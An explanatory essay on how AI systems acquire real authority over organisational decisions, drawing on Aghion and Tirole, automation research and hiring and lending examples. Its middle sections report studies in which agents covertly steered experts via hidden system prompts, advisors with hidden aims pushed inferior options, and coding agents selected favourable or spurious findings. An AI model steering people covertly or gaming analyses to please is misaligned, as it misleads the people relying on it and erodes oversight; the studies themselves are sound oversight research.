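# How AI systems gain authority in organisational workflows before a human reviews the case

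## Formal authority, real authority and delegation to an AI system

Many organisations use AI systems to score loan applications, shortlist job candidates or rank suppliers, and an employee then approves the result. Organisations usually say that the AI advises and the human decides. The accuracy of that description depends on how much of the decision is still open when the human first looks at the case. Economists and organisation theorists studied the same problem in human subordinates decades ago, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

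A credit officer at a bank might receive a small-business loan application with a risk score, a one-page summary of the accounts and a recommendation to approve up to a certain limit. The officer reads the summary, sees nothing odd and clicks approve. The officer could have refused, and the officer's name goes on the record. But the officer did not choose which facts went into the summary, estimate the chance of default or propose the limit, so it is unclear who made the decision.

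The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, opens with almost the same officer. Bader argues that the signature establishes who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. That seems right, though Bader doesn't measure how often the accountable person isn't the one who shaped the decision. The setting is at least becoming more common. Bader cites OECD figures showing that AI use rose from 8.7% of firms in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

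Even before AI, one person rarely made an organisation's decisions alone. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*, quotes his view that the components of almost any decision trace back to many people, even when one person bears the final responsibility. The essay criticises Simon for assuming that these components would combine sensibly and for paying little attention to how combining them goes wrong. In the bank, one system now contributes most of the components on every file, so a flaw in how it treats the accounts recurs in every file.

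### Aghion and Tirole's model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model that distinguishes two kinds of authority. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make or approve a decision, and *real authority* is effective control over what is decided, whoever signs. In the paper's examples, which involve only humans, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Formal and real authority separate because some people have more information than others. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate, and wants roughly the same things, does better by accepting the subordinate's proposal.

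The model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate), who can carry out one project from a list or none at all. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. The agent learns everything about the projects with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal separately learns everything with probability E. A principal who knows the projects picks the best one for the principal, whatever the agent proposed. A principal who knows nothing approves the proposal of an agent who does know. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability

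(1 − E)e.

Suppose a subordinate is almost always informed about a case (e = 0.95). If the principal is informed about 40% of cases (E = 0.4), the subordinate controls 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 of them. If E falls to 0.1, perhaps because the caseload has grown, the subordinate's share rises to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. This increase comes entirely from the principal knowing less, since the subordinate has the same job description and does no better work than before.

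The principal investigates less when the agent is more capable because there is less to gain, not out of laziness. Let E and e be the probabilities that the principal's and the agent's investigations succeed. Call the profit from the principal's ideal project B, and suppose the agent's favourite yields on average a fraction α of that, which Aghion and Tirole call the congruence between the two parties. Before the cost of investigating, the principal expects EB + (1 − E)eαB, so raising E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit. With α at 0.9, this gain is 0.55B when the agent succeeds half the time and only 0.145B when the agent succeeds 95% of the time. As the agent improves, the principal therefore has less reason to check, and the agent ends up controlling more. A credit officer who has watched a system perform well for a year faces a similar calculation.

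Workload has the same effect. A principal who oversees many agents finds it harder to attend to each one, so E falls for all of them. Urgency also lowers E. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the principal starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, and each day of checking loses a day of profit. The principal checks only briefly if the product will soon be obsolete, and not at all if congruence is high enough. They mention outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished, and who then usually have little choice but to accept it. A reviewer who first sees a case after an AI system has finished with it is in much the same position.

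An uninformed principal isn't always helpless, though. The complete loss of control depends on the assumption that the principal prefers the agent's favourite project to no project. Aghion and Tirole give a counterexample in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money, and the agent can prove facts about the projects, the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the losing one. The credit officer is in roughly this position with a payslip, which the officer can demand and verify. A bare score is soft information in the model's terms, which the officer can take as a suggestion but can't verify.

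Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to observe real authority is to count how often principals overrule agents, correcting for agents who hold back proposals they expect to fail. Their own model shows that the count is hard to interpret, because agents who are overruled equally often can control very different shares of decisions. In its simplest version, α is the chance that both parties favour the same project. An informed principal overrules only when the favourites differ, so the overruled share of proposals is E(1 − α), where E is the chance that the principal is informed. This share is 2% when E = 0.1 and α = 0.8, and also when E = 0.4 and α = 0.95. If the agent's chance of being informed, e, is 0.95, the agent controls about 86% of decisions in the first case and 57% in the second.

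### Where an AI system differs from a subordinate

The formula applies to an AI system better than the account of motivation behind it does. Aghion and Tirole's agent wants perks, a reputation or an easier job, and works harder when the principal interferes less, because the effort is then more likely to lead to a project the agent likes. (Formally, the agent raises e until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is the private benefit from the agent's favourite project.) Much of their case for delegation rests on this response. They also find that a firm should take on more subordinates than would be profitable if everyone's effort stayed fixed, because an overloaded boss interferes less and the subordinates then show more initiative.

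A credit-scoring system's accuracy on the next file doesn't depend on whether the officer studies that file. Without an effort response to lighter supervision, the equation for the best span of control no longer supports deliberately overloading the officer. The bank still loses control when the officer has too many files, but it gets no extra initiative in return.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has learned nothing recommends doing nothing, since a random project could hurt the agent too. Many scoring systems, by contrast, return a number for every file, including files unlike anything in their training data. If the officer cannot tell a well-founded score from an empty one, e measures how often the system produces a score, which is almost always, rather than how often the score is informative. The system's share of control then approaches 1 − E regardless of the quality of its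 scores.

An AI system's objective can differ from the organisation's even if the system has no interests of its own. A bank may care about a customer's profitability over ten years while the system predicts default within one, and that mismatch lowers congruence (α). The vendor is another source of mismatch. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models, and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which the organisation delegates judgement to a system whose recommendations the vendor has already limited. Aghion and Tirole's principal could raise congruence by recruiting differently or training new staff. A bank that rents a proprietary model, by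 contrast, can rewrite the prompts and rearrange the workflow but can't change the vendor's training choices.

Park also formalises how tight those limits are by treating the vendor's training as a budget for how far the system's recommendations can move from their default. Park expresses this budget as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a system picks option B in 90% of runs under neutral wording, moving it even to an equal split takes a budget of at least 0.51 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). The minimum rises to 1.61 nats if the starting figure is 99%, and to 2.76 if it is 99.9%. Park then compared an open-weight model before and after alignment training, the stage at which a vendor tunes a model toward values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The aligned version was substantially less able to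 change its recommendation when the context gave legitimate reasons to. The test used 20 constructed two-way choices, so it bears on what a model will recommend under pressure but does not measure what managers do with the recommendation.

### Uncertainty absorption and the four stages of automation

Officers usually know something about a case, whereas in the formula they either know it or don't, and what they know has passed through other people. March and Simon call this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1993; first published 1958). Someone close to the facts draws a conclusion and passes it up without the evidence or its gaps and doubts. The next person then treats the conclusion as fact.

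Suppose a loan applicant's bank statements show eleven months of steady income and one month with a large unexplained deposit. An extraction tool records the average monthly income, which the deposit has raised. A scoring model combines this average with forty other fields and returns a 4% probability of default, which the interface displays as "low risk" in green. Nothing on the loan officer's screen would prompt a question about the deposit. Every step worked as its designers intended, but the officer can dispute the rating only by redoing the work that the bank bought the system to avoid.

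Human clerks absorbed uncertainty for credit officers too, and any summary does this to some extent. But an officer could ask the clerk whether anything had looked strange. An officer who thinks to ask a language model the same question today may get a useful answer.

Absorbing uncertainty for other people is also a source of power. Hickson's *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* describes a theory that departments gain power when they can cope with uncertainty, are hard to replace and are central to other departments' work. The theory concerns departments, so extending it to software is a guess, though a fairly natural one. A scoring system that feeds every later step, in a bank that has let its analysts go, has all three properties.

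Breaking the work into parts helps show where a system gains its influence. An older scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank rates the automation of a whole job at one of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start by observing that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on the decision. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

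In the credit file, acquisition means pulling the accounts and the credit-bureau record, analysis produces the default probability, selection sets the limit, and action sends the offer. A bank can leave the officer to select the limit and send the offer, and truthfully say that a human decides, while acquisition and analysis run unsupervised. The officer's decision then relies on any errors made in those two stages. Even a system that only gathers documents can determine the outcome. If it misses the record of a second mortgage, a careful human analysis of everything else will still be wrong. The officer's job also changes from judging an applicant to judging the system's assessment of the applicant, which probably takes different information and skills.

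### Assigned authority and exercised influence

*Assigned authority* is what the organisation has said an AI system may do at a given step of a workflow. Under the bank's policy, for example, the score might be one input among several. *Exercised influence* is how much the outcome would change if the AI system's output had been different, which cannot be determined from a policy document.

An officer can agree with the system without being influenced by it. If the officer read the accounts and would have approved the loan whatever the label's colour, the system had no influence on that file. If a red label would have led the officer to refuse, the label determined the outcome, even if the policy describes it as one input among several. In Aghion and Tirole's model, exercised influence is (1 − E)e because a principal who knows the projects ignores the proposal completely. The formula gives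 too low a figure if an officer who has read the whole file still leans towards the score.

*Miscalibrated delegation* occurs when a system exercises more or less influence than the organisation assigned to it, or than the evidence about the system supports. Both comparisons are needed. If a bank gave a system full control over small loans without ever testing it, the system's influence would match what the bank assigned, but the delegation would still be miscalibrated because the bank would have no test evidence to support it.

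Most concern is about AI systems having too much influence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. A loan officer shows it by approving a bad loan because the label is green, or by overlooking a forged statement because no alert appeared. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn that in high-volume settings a nominally supervised system can become a rubber stamp, with the machine supplying the framing, the alternatives and the default. They reserve the term "AI delegation" for using an AI output in a consequential decision with limited verification, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. They concede that evidence of large-scale delegation in this sense is still thin. Most of the studies they review examine intentions, willingness, adoption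 or self-reported use, and few observe what people actually relied on.

The cited research has mixed findings. People over-rely on automation in some settings and under-use it in others, and some reject it after seeing it make a mistake. In other experiments, people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers tend to defer too much to an AI system.

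Overriding a reliable system can also add mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system misjudges 5% of files and an officer working alone misjudges 15%. Over 1,000 files, the system's recommendations contain 50 mistakes. If the officer distrusts the system and substitutes their own judgement on 200 files, without knowing which recommendations are wrong, the mistakes in those files rise from about 10 to about 30, and the total rises from 50 to 70. The officer's record would still look like strong independent oversight. With the same number of interventions, the officer could have cut the total well below 50 if they had known something relevant that was missing from the system's data, such as which local suppliers were about to close, and had used it to choose the files.

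## How the first pass sets the question and the options

The *first pass* is the work done on a case before any person has formed a view of it. When an AI system does the first pass, its output usually determines how the outcome is measured, which facts appear in the summary, which options are listed and which one goes ahead if nobody objects. A credit officer who overrides the system's recommendation, for example, is still working within these earlier choices.

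Park says organisations hand this work to language models because the models can sort incoming cases, propose alternatives that would take too much work to find by hand, condense long files, and answer a manager's what-if questions. Only the what-if questions require the manager to be thinking about the case already. Park also contrasts language models with older prediction tools. A loan officer who is given a probability of default must still work out what to do about it. A language model typically proposes an action and gives reasons, so the officer has less left to decide.

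Omissions in a summary are much harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a caseworker gets a one-page summary of a 40-page interview. The caseworker can look up the passage behind a false statement and correct it in a minute or two. But if the summary leaves out the applicant's only mention of a second address, nothing on the page looks wrong, and the caseworker would have to read all 40 pages to find the gap, which is the work the summary was meant to save. An error rate based on what reviewers notice will therefore tend to undercount omissions.

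A missing option is just as hard to notice on a list. The first figure people see also tends to pull their later judgements towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored on the listed price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

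### The Anthropic trial

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that the agent does the technical work while the expert using it decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomised trial. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and make a policy recommendation.

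The client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board asked for a productivity gain of about 3–4% but didn't define productivity. The analysts had to make four methodological choices to estimate the gain, and each could move the estimate by several percentage points.

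Turner (2026) reproduces both options for each choice in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how enrolled and unenrolled farms changed over time (difference-in-differences), or compare their productivity levels after adjusting for other differences. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the full membership, and weight every farm equally or by its production.

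The choice of measure alone could decide the answer. Suppose the service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 6% and its operating costs by 5%. Yield per dollar spent then rises by only about 1%. The service would pass the board's test if the measure were yield per hectare and fail if it were yield per dollar, even though both calculations are correct.

For each analyst, a coin flip set which side of each choice the agent would favour, and another did the same for the final recommendation. The agent received a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) to argue for that side. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade-press article, reports that the agent was also instructed to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent had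 been assigned a position.

On the four methodological choices, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. The probability of picking a given option differed by 72 percentage points between analysts whose agents leaned opposite ways. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices depended on the coin flip. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option anyway, and the agent favoured that option about half the time by luck, which adds the 14 points needed to reach 86%. The 72 points are a direct estimate of exercised influence, because the coin flips show what analysts chose when the agent's output was different.

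According to Cornelißen, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. The switching figures probably rest on far fewer cases than the 86% does, because the agent usually stated its side first.

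The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cut-off. But a trial with 50 people could easily miss a real effect of that size, so the result doesn't rule out a direct influence on the recommendation. The trial also didn't settle whether the lean led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110).

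The earlier choices, though, had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the way the agent leaned on the four methodological choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The four coin flips that set those leans have sixteen possible combinations, so with only 50 analysts some of that accuracy may be luck. The influence is still plausible, because the measure and method an analyst accepts can affect whether the estimate falls above or below the board's threshold.

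Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

Both options were defensible each time, but the board's decision could still depend on which one was used, and the board didn't know that the choice was random. The analyst's competence seems defensible, since someone with no preference between two reasonable measures may as well take the agent's suggestion. Turner worries about this kind of analysis, in which the code and calculations are correct but the conclusion depends on judgement calls that the author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors will find none and approve it.

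The trial's analysis plan was registered only after the first 17 analysts had started, so early results could in principle have influenced it. An effect of 72 points is too large to depend on details of the analysis, so the late registration matters mainly for the borderline findings. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agronomist would probably have had an opinion about yield per hectare before the agent offered one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect. However, with subgroups of 50 people, the trial could have detected only large differences.

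The agent may also have improved the work. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. But the analysts were not randomly assigned to the two groups. According to 新智元, 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without the agent, so the comparison is between about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. People who turn down an agent may also differ in skill or habits from people who accept one.

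*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science hiring assessment from a large US company. People who handed over more of the work got further through the assessment, but their solutions were invalid more often. The experts tended to split the problem up and check what the agent produced, and they got less of it done. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't separate the effect of delegating from differences between people who delegated more and less.

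### Leans that nobody planted

Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent a preference for one of the two options and told it to argue for that option, an instruction ordinary agents don't get. If an ordinary agent presented both options even-handedly, we could infer little about everyday use from the 86% figure.

The unmodified agent is clearly biased towards certain options. Cornelißen reports that when the agent was given the same task without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-way choices have 32 possible combinations, so an agent that chose at random would pick any particular one about 3% of the time.

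The 72 points are a good estimate of how far an agent instructed to persuade can move people, but the effect of this lean in everyday use is still unknown. The check measured how consistently the agent picks a side, and the trial measured how far people follow an agent that argues for one. An unmodified agent may argue more mildly, or may favour options that most analysts would have picked anyway, which would reduce its influence. Its influence could also be larger in some settings, because an agent that codes one option without discussing it gives the analyst even less reason to object.

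Planted leans can also move people towards options that are plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 233 participants rated options for everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI advisor. The researchers designed one of the four options in each decision to be the best. Advisors with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants still called those advisors helpful. The shifts may be smaller than in the Anthropic trial because a bad option is harder to argue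 for, or because the participants had already rated the options themselves, but the two designs differ too much to tell.

Several researchers have run agents without a human partner to look for biases that nobody deliberately introduced. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, first measured four agents' existing beliefs, such as whether they thought alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination was more likely to cause throat cancer. Yang then gave the agents numerically identical data under different labels. In the medical task, 20,000 synthetic patient records contained a real harmful effect from an exposure labelled as alcohol use, vaccination or "exposure X".

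Each agent could choose which factors to adjust for. An agent that adjusted for demographics and for the patients' health before the exposure would recover the true effect, an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. An agent that also adjusted for later check-ups and medication could find a smaller effect or none. The exposure can itself change how often people see a doctor, so adjusting for those visits removes part of the effect being measured.

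Yang ran the agents 1,800 times across medicine, election fraud and military forecasting. In all three fields, they answered yes most often when the label matched their prior beliefs, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it contradicted those beliefs. The correct answer in the main version of every task was yes, so prior beliefs could lead an agent to miss something real. Some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label, most clearly in the medical task. When Yang gave the agents less discretion in that task, the differences shrank but some remained. Yang accepts that prior knowledge can improve an answer. But an organisation often hands over a file to learn what that file shows, and the result then depends partly on beliefs that are not in the record.

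Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, partly disagree. They gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a dataset that 73 human teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times, and neither settled on a single method. Codex matched the variety of the human teams, and Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex. When the researchers wrote an anti-immigration view into the prompt, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not change.

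An explicit instruction to look for results that supported the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code. Its share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. The agent left out the rule for converting estimates into a verdict rather than loosening it. A manager who read only the conclusion would have got nearly the opposite answer from essentially the same estimates.

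The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yang studied beliefs that the agents already had, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues supplied a belief in the prompt. Yang also designed the data so that different reasonable choices would lead to different answers. In the immigration data, most estimates from every group were statistically indistinguishable from zero (about 59% for the human teams, 77% for Claude Code and 61% for Codex), so an agent's beliefs had less room to affect the conclusions.

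The variety in this study is also compatible with the 91% repetition in the Anthropic check. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every statistical model that an agent fitted, while the Anthropic figure covers the options an agent finally chose. An agent can try fifty specifications and still put the same one at the top of its report every time. The papers also tested different versions of the models, and such findings may not hold for long.

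The user's wording of the request can also bias the first pass. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result on such data about 5% of the time. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. A person would have to run 15 independent tests on such data and report the best one to get a significant result 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and would need about 76 tests to reach 98%.

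The agents behaved less uniformly on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues reran them on subsamples and compared how often each agent picked its original analysis overall with how often it did so when the result looked favourable. On a well-known economics dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to pick its original analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification every time. A manager therefore can't tell whether an agent selects for favourable results without testing it on the kind of task it will do.

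### What the vendor fixes

A user can change some of these leans easily. In the Anthropic trial, a system prompt was enough to make the agent argue for either side of a choice, even though the unmodified agent nearly always chose the same way. An organisation that knew about those preferences could have replaced them with its own. Park's *behavioural feasible set* concerns leans that are harder to shift. It is the range of recommendations a system can produce under the constraints its vendor has trained into it.

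Let p₀ be the probabilities with which a system recommends each action under neutral wording, and p the probabilities under some other wording. The feasible set contains every p that satisfies

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and κ is the budget that the vendor's training leaves for moving away from the default. Prompts, workflow changes and users' queries can move the system around inside the set, but only someone with access to the model's weights can enlarge it.

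With two options, reversing a recommendation means pushing the probability of the favoured option below one half. The divergence grows as p moves further from p₀, so the cheapest possible reversal stops right at one half. The required budget is then at least

−½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)],

which gives the 0.51 nats for a baseline of 90% and the 1.61 nats for 99%. The formula has no upper limit as p₀ approaches 1, and this makes firm defaults hard to assess from outside. A buyer who runs a neutral case 100 times could easily see the same recommendation every time from a system at 99% and from one at 99.9%. Yet the second system's recommendation would be much harder to reverse.

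The vendor also fixes how a system weighs competing interests. Park had models rank stakeholders, such as customers or shareholders, and converted the rankings into weights. Suppose the default weights for four groups are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The absolute differences between these weights and an even split add up to 0.4. By Pinsker's inequality, reducing that total to ε takes a budget of at least (0.4 − ε)²/2, or 0.045 nats for a target of 0.1. This minimum is much smaller than the 0.51 nats needed to reverse a 90% recommendation, so modest changes of emphasis may be possible where a reversal isn't.

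In Park's experiments, alignment training moved the weights towards different priorities rather than making them neutral, and it could reverse the original order of the groups. A company that rents such a model takes on the vendor's undisclosed ordering of whose interests matter. The evidence for commercial models is indirect, because Park couldn't compare versions from before and after training and had to infer the constraint from how little the recommendations moved. The leading commercial models were about as rigid as the aligned open-weight model, or more so.

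Organisations sometimes want rigid systems. In Park's model, flexibility trades off against safety, so a vendor that makes dangerous or dishonest recommendations harder to obtain also rules out some legitimate ones. A bank might well prefer a system that no branch manager can talk into approving a doubtful loan. But the bank didn't choose the system's limits and can find them only by testing.

### Several approvals from one model

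Organisations often guard against one person's mistake by requiring several people to approve a decision. This works to the extent that the approvers make different mistakes. If an analyst, a manager and a risk officer consult the same model, they are all exposed to the same bias.

The figures from the Anthropic trial allow a rough estimate of how much protection this removes. If three reviewers working alone are each equally likely to choose either of two equally defensible options, all three will agree 25% of the time. If each works with an agent that has the same lean, and follows it 86% of the time, the chance that all three agree rises to 0.86³ + 0.14³, or about 64%. For five reviewers, it rises from about 6% to 47%. If a coin flip had set the lean, as in the trial, their agreement would contain no information about which option was better.

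Adding more reviewers doesn't help much. On the same assumptions, the correlation between any two reviewers' choices is 0.72², or about 0.52. The usual formula for correlated votes makes n reviewers as reliable on average as

n / [1 + 0.52(n − 1)]

independent ones. Three reviewers are then worth about 1.5 independent reviewers and ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth two. Real reviewers have views of their own and may consult different files, which would lower the correlation. A later reviewer who can see the earlier approvals may also be more inclined to agree, which would raise it.

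The same thing can happen across organisations. IT之家 reports that the trial's researchers warned that many teams using one model with consistent defaults could produce a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent. In a post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern about research, where one system's analytical choices could shape what a whole field believes. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, already used coding agents regularly.

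Human analysts disagree far more openly. When 73 teams used the same data to study immigration and social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Readers can see from this spread how much the answer depends on the method. If all 73 teams had accepted one agent's preferred specification, they might have published a narrow range of estimates, and readers would have had much less reason to doubt them.

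Using models from different vendors should reduce the problem, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Yang's four agents came from four companies, yet each label either matched the beliefs of all four or went against them all. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex both departed from the human teams in the same direction on one outcome, a scale that combines several survey questions to measure support for social policy. They suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did. If so, a reviewer who switched from one agent to the other would still have received much the same measure.

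## How ranking and screening decide which cases a person sees

Every analyst in the Anthropic trial had the whole dataset and could have checked any of the agent's suggestions against it. Many reviewers can't do that, because software has removed most of the cases before they start.

Usually, an AI system gives each case a score, software sorts the cases by score, and a person looks at those above a cut-off. *Ranking* means putting cases in an order that affects which ones people look at first. *Screening* means removing cases so that no person normally sees them. A recruiter with a ranked list of 1,000 applicants can still scroll down to number 700. If the software has screened that applicant out, the recruiter has to know that the file exists and go looking for it.

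The difference between ranking and screening shrinks when time is short. Reading 1,000 résumés at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. A recruiter with three hours can read only the top 180, so the applicant ranked 181st is in effect screened out. The recruiter could still search the full list for a particular skill or read the lower-ranked résumés later.

Employers often say that a person reviews every rejection. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. At the other 79%, review could mean anything from reading each file to confirming a batch of rejections with one click.

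### An invented example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 10 jobs and 100 of them are suitable. An AI system forwards 80 applicants, 60 of them suitable, to a recruiter, who hires 10.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded to the recruiter | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Screened out | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| All applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

By most standards this system works well. Of the 80 applicants it forwarded, 60 (75%) are suitable, compared with about 8 if the 80 had been drawn at random. But the system also made 920 of the 990 rejections, or 93%, even though the recruiter seems to be in charge, having turned down 70 of the 80. The 920 include 40 suitable applicants, and the recruiter cannot override those rejections without seeing the files. Better training or more time per file would improve only the recruiter's choice among the 80.

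The employer may barely notice the loss, since it still has 60 suitable people for 10 jobs. It would lose more if it wanted the best applicant. If the system misses suitable applicants at random, there is a 40% chance that the best one is among the 920. The 40 suitable applicants it missed lose any chance of a job. If they have something in common, such as a career break or a foreign degree, the employer is excluding a group without anyone having chosen to.

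When an organisation screens applicants in several stages, the losses of suitable applicants compound. If each of seven stages kept 90% of the suitable applicants who reached it, only 48% would remain at the end (0.9⁷). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, includes an audit of a public employment service with a seven-stage, partly automated process. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. It found that groups that looked equal in the totals fared differently when the results were broken down by salary level, age and combinations of characteristics.

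Applicants can also drop out of a hiring process without anyone rejecting them. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers advertised four real jobs, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI-led interview. Only 1,108 completed it. The paper plausibly suggests that finishing the interview may signal a stronger interest in the job. But in its second experiment, where a similar share finished, the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and some applicants may not have had the time.

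### Capacity and the cut-off

In the example, the system might forward 80 applicants because a recruiter who spends six minutes on each file can read 80 in a day. Ranking 81st does not make an applicant unsuitable. If the next advertisement draws 2,000 similar applicants, the 80 places go to the top 4% instead of the top 8%. Someone who would have ranked 60th now ranks about 120th and is not forwarded, despite having the same résumé and score.

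Corporate job postings often attract more than 200 applications each, according to *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025). Some applications have to go unread, and a score is probably a better basis for choosing which ones than the order of arrival. But the organisation makes a mistake if it later treats applicants whose files it had no time to read as applicants it judged unsuitable.

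Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can find breast cancers that a mammogram misses, but trained staff are scarce and the machines are expensive. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that used an AI score to choose among women whose mammograms looked normal. The researchers invited women with scores in the top 6.9% and randomly selected some of those who joined to have an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the women who had the scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure".

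The trial's result strongly supports scanning the women in the top 6.9%, but it doesn't show that this is the right cut-off. Women just below it might have gained nearly as much from a scan, and the trial didn't offer them one. A hospital with twice as many scanners would have good reason to test a lower cut-off.

The score may measure something other than merit. A recruitment firm studied in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) screens online applicants by an "engagement score", which rises with the amount of detail in their expression of interest. This may pick out people who want the job, but it also favours people who write long answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted when the language model evaluating their résumés had also generated them.

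### Selective labels

An employer's ordinary records can't show how many suitable applicants the system misses, because the employer learns how people perform only by hiring them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending as another example, since a bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court.

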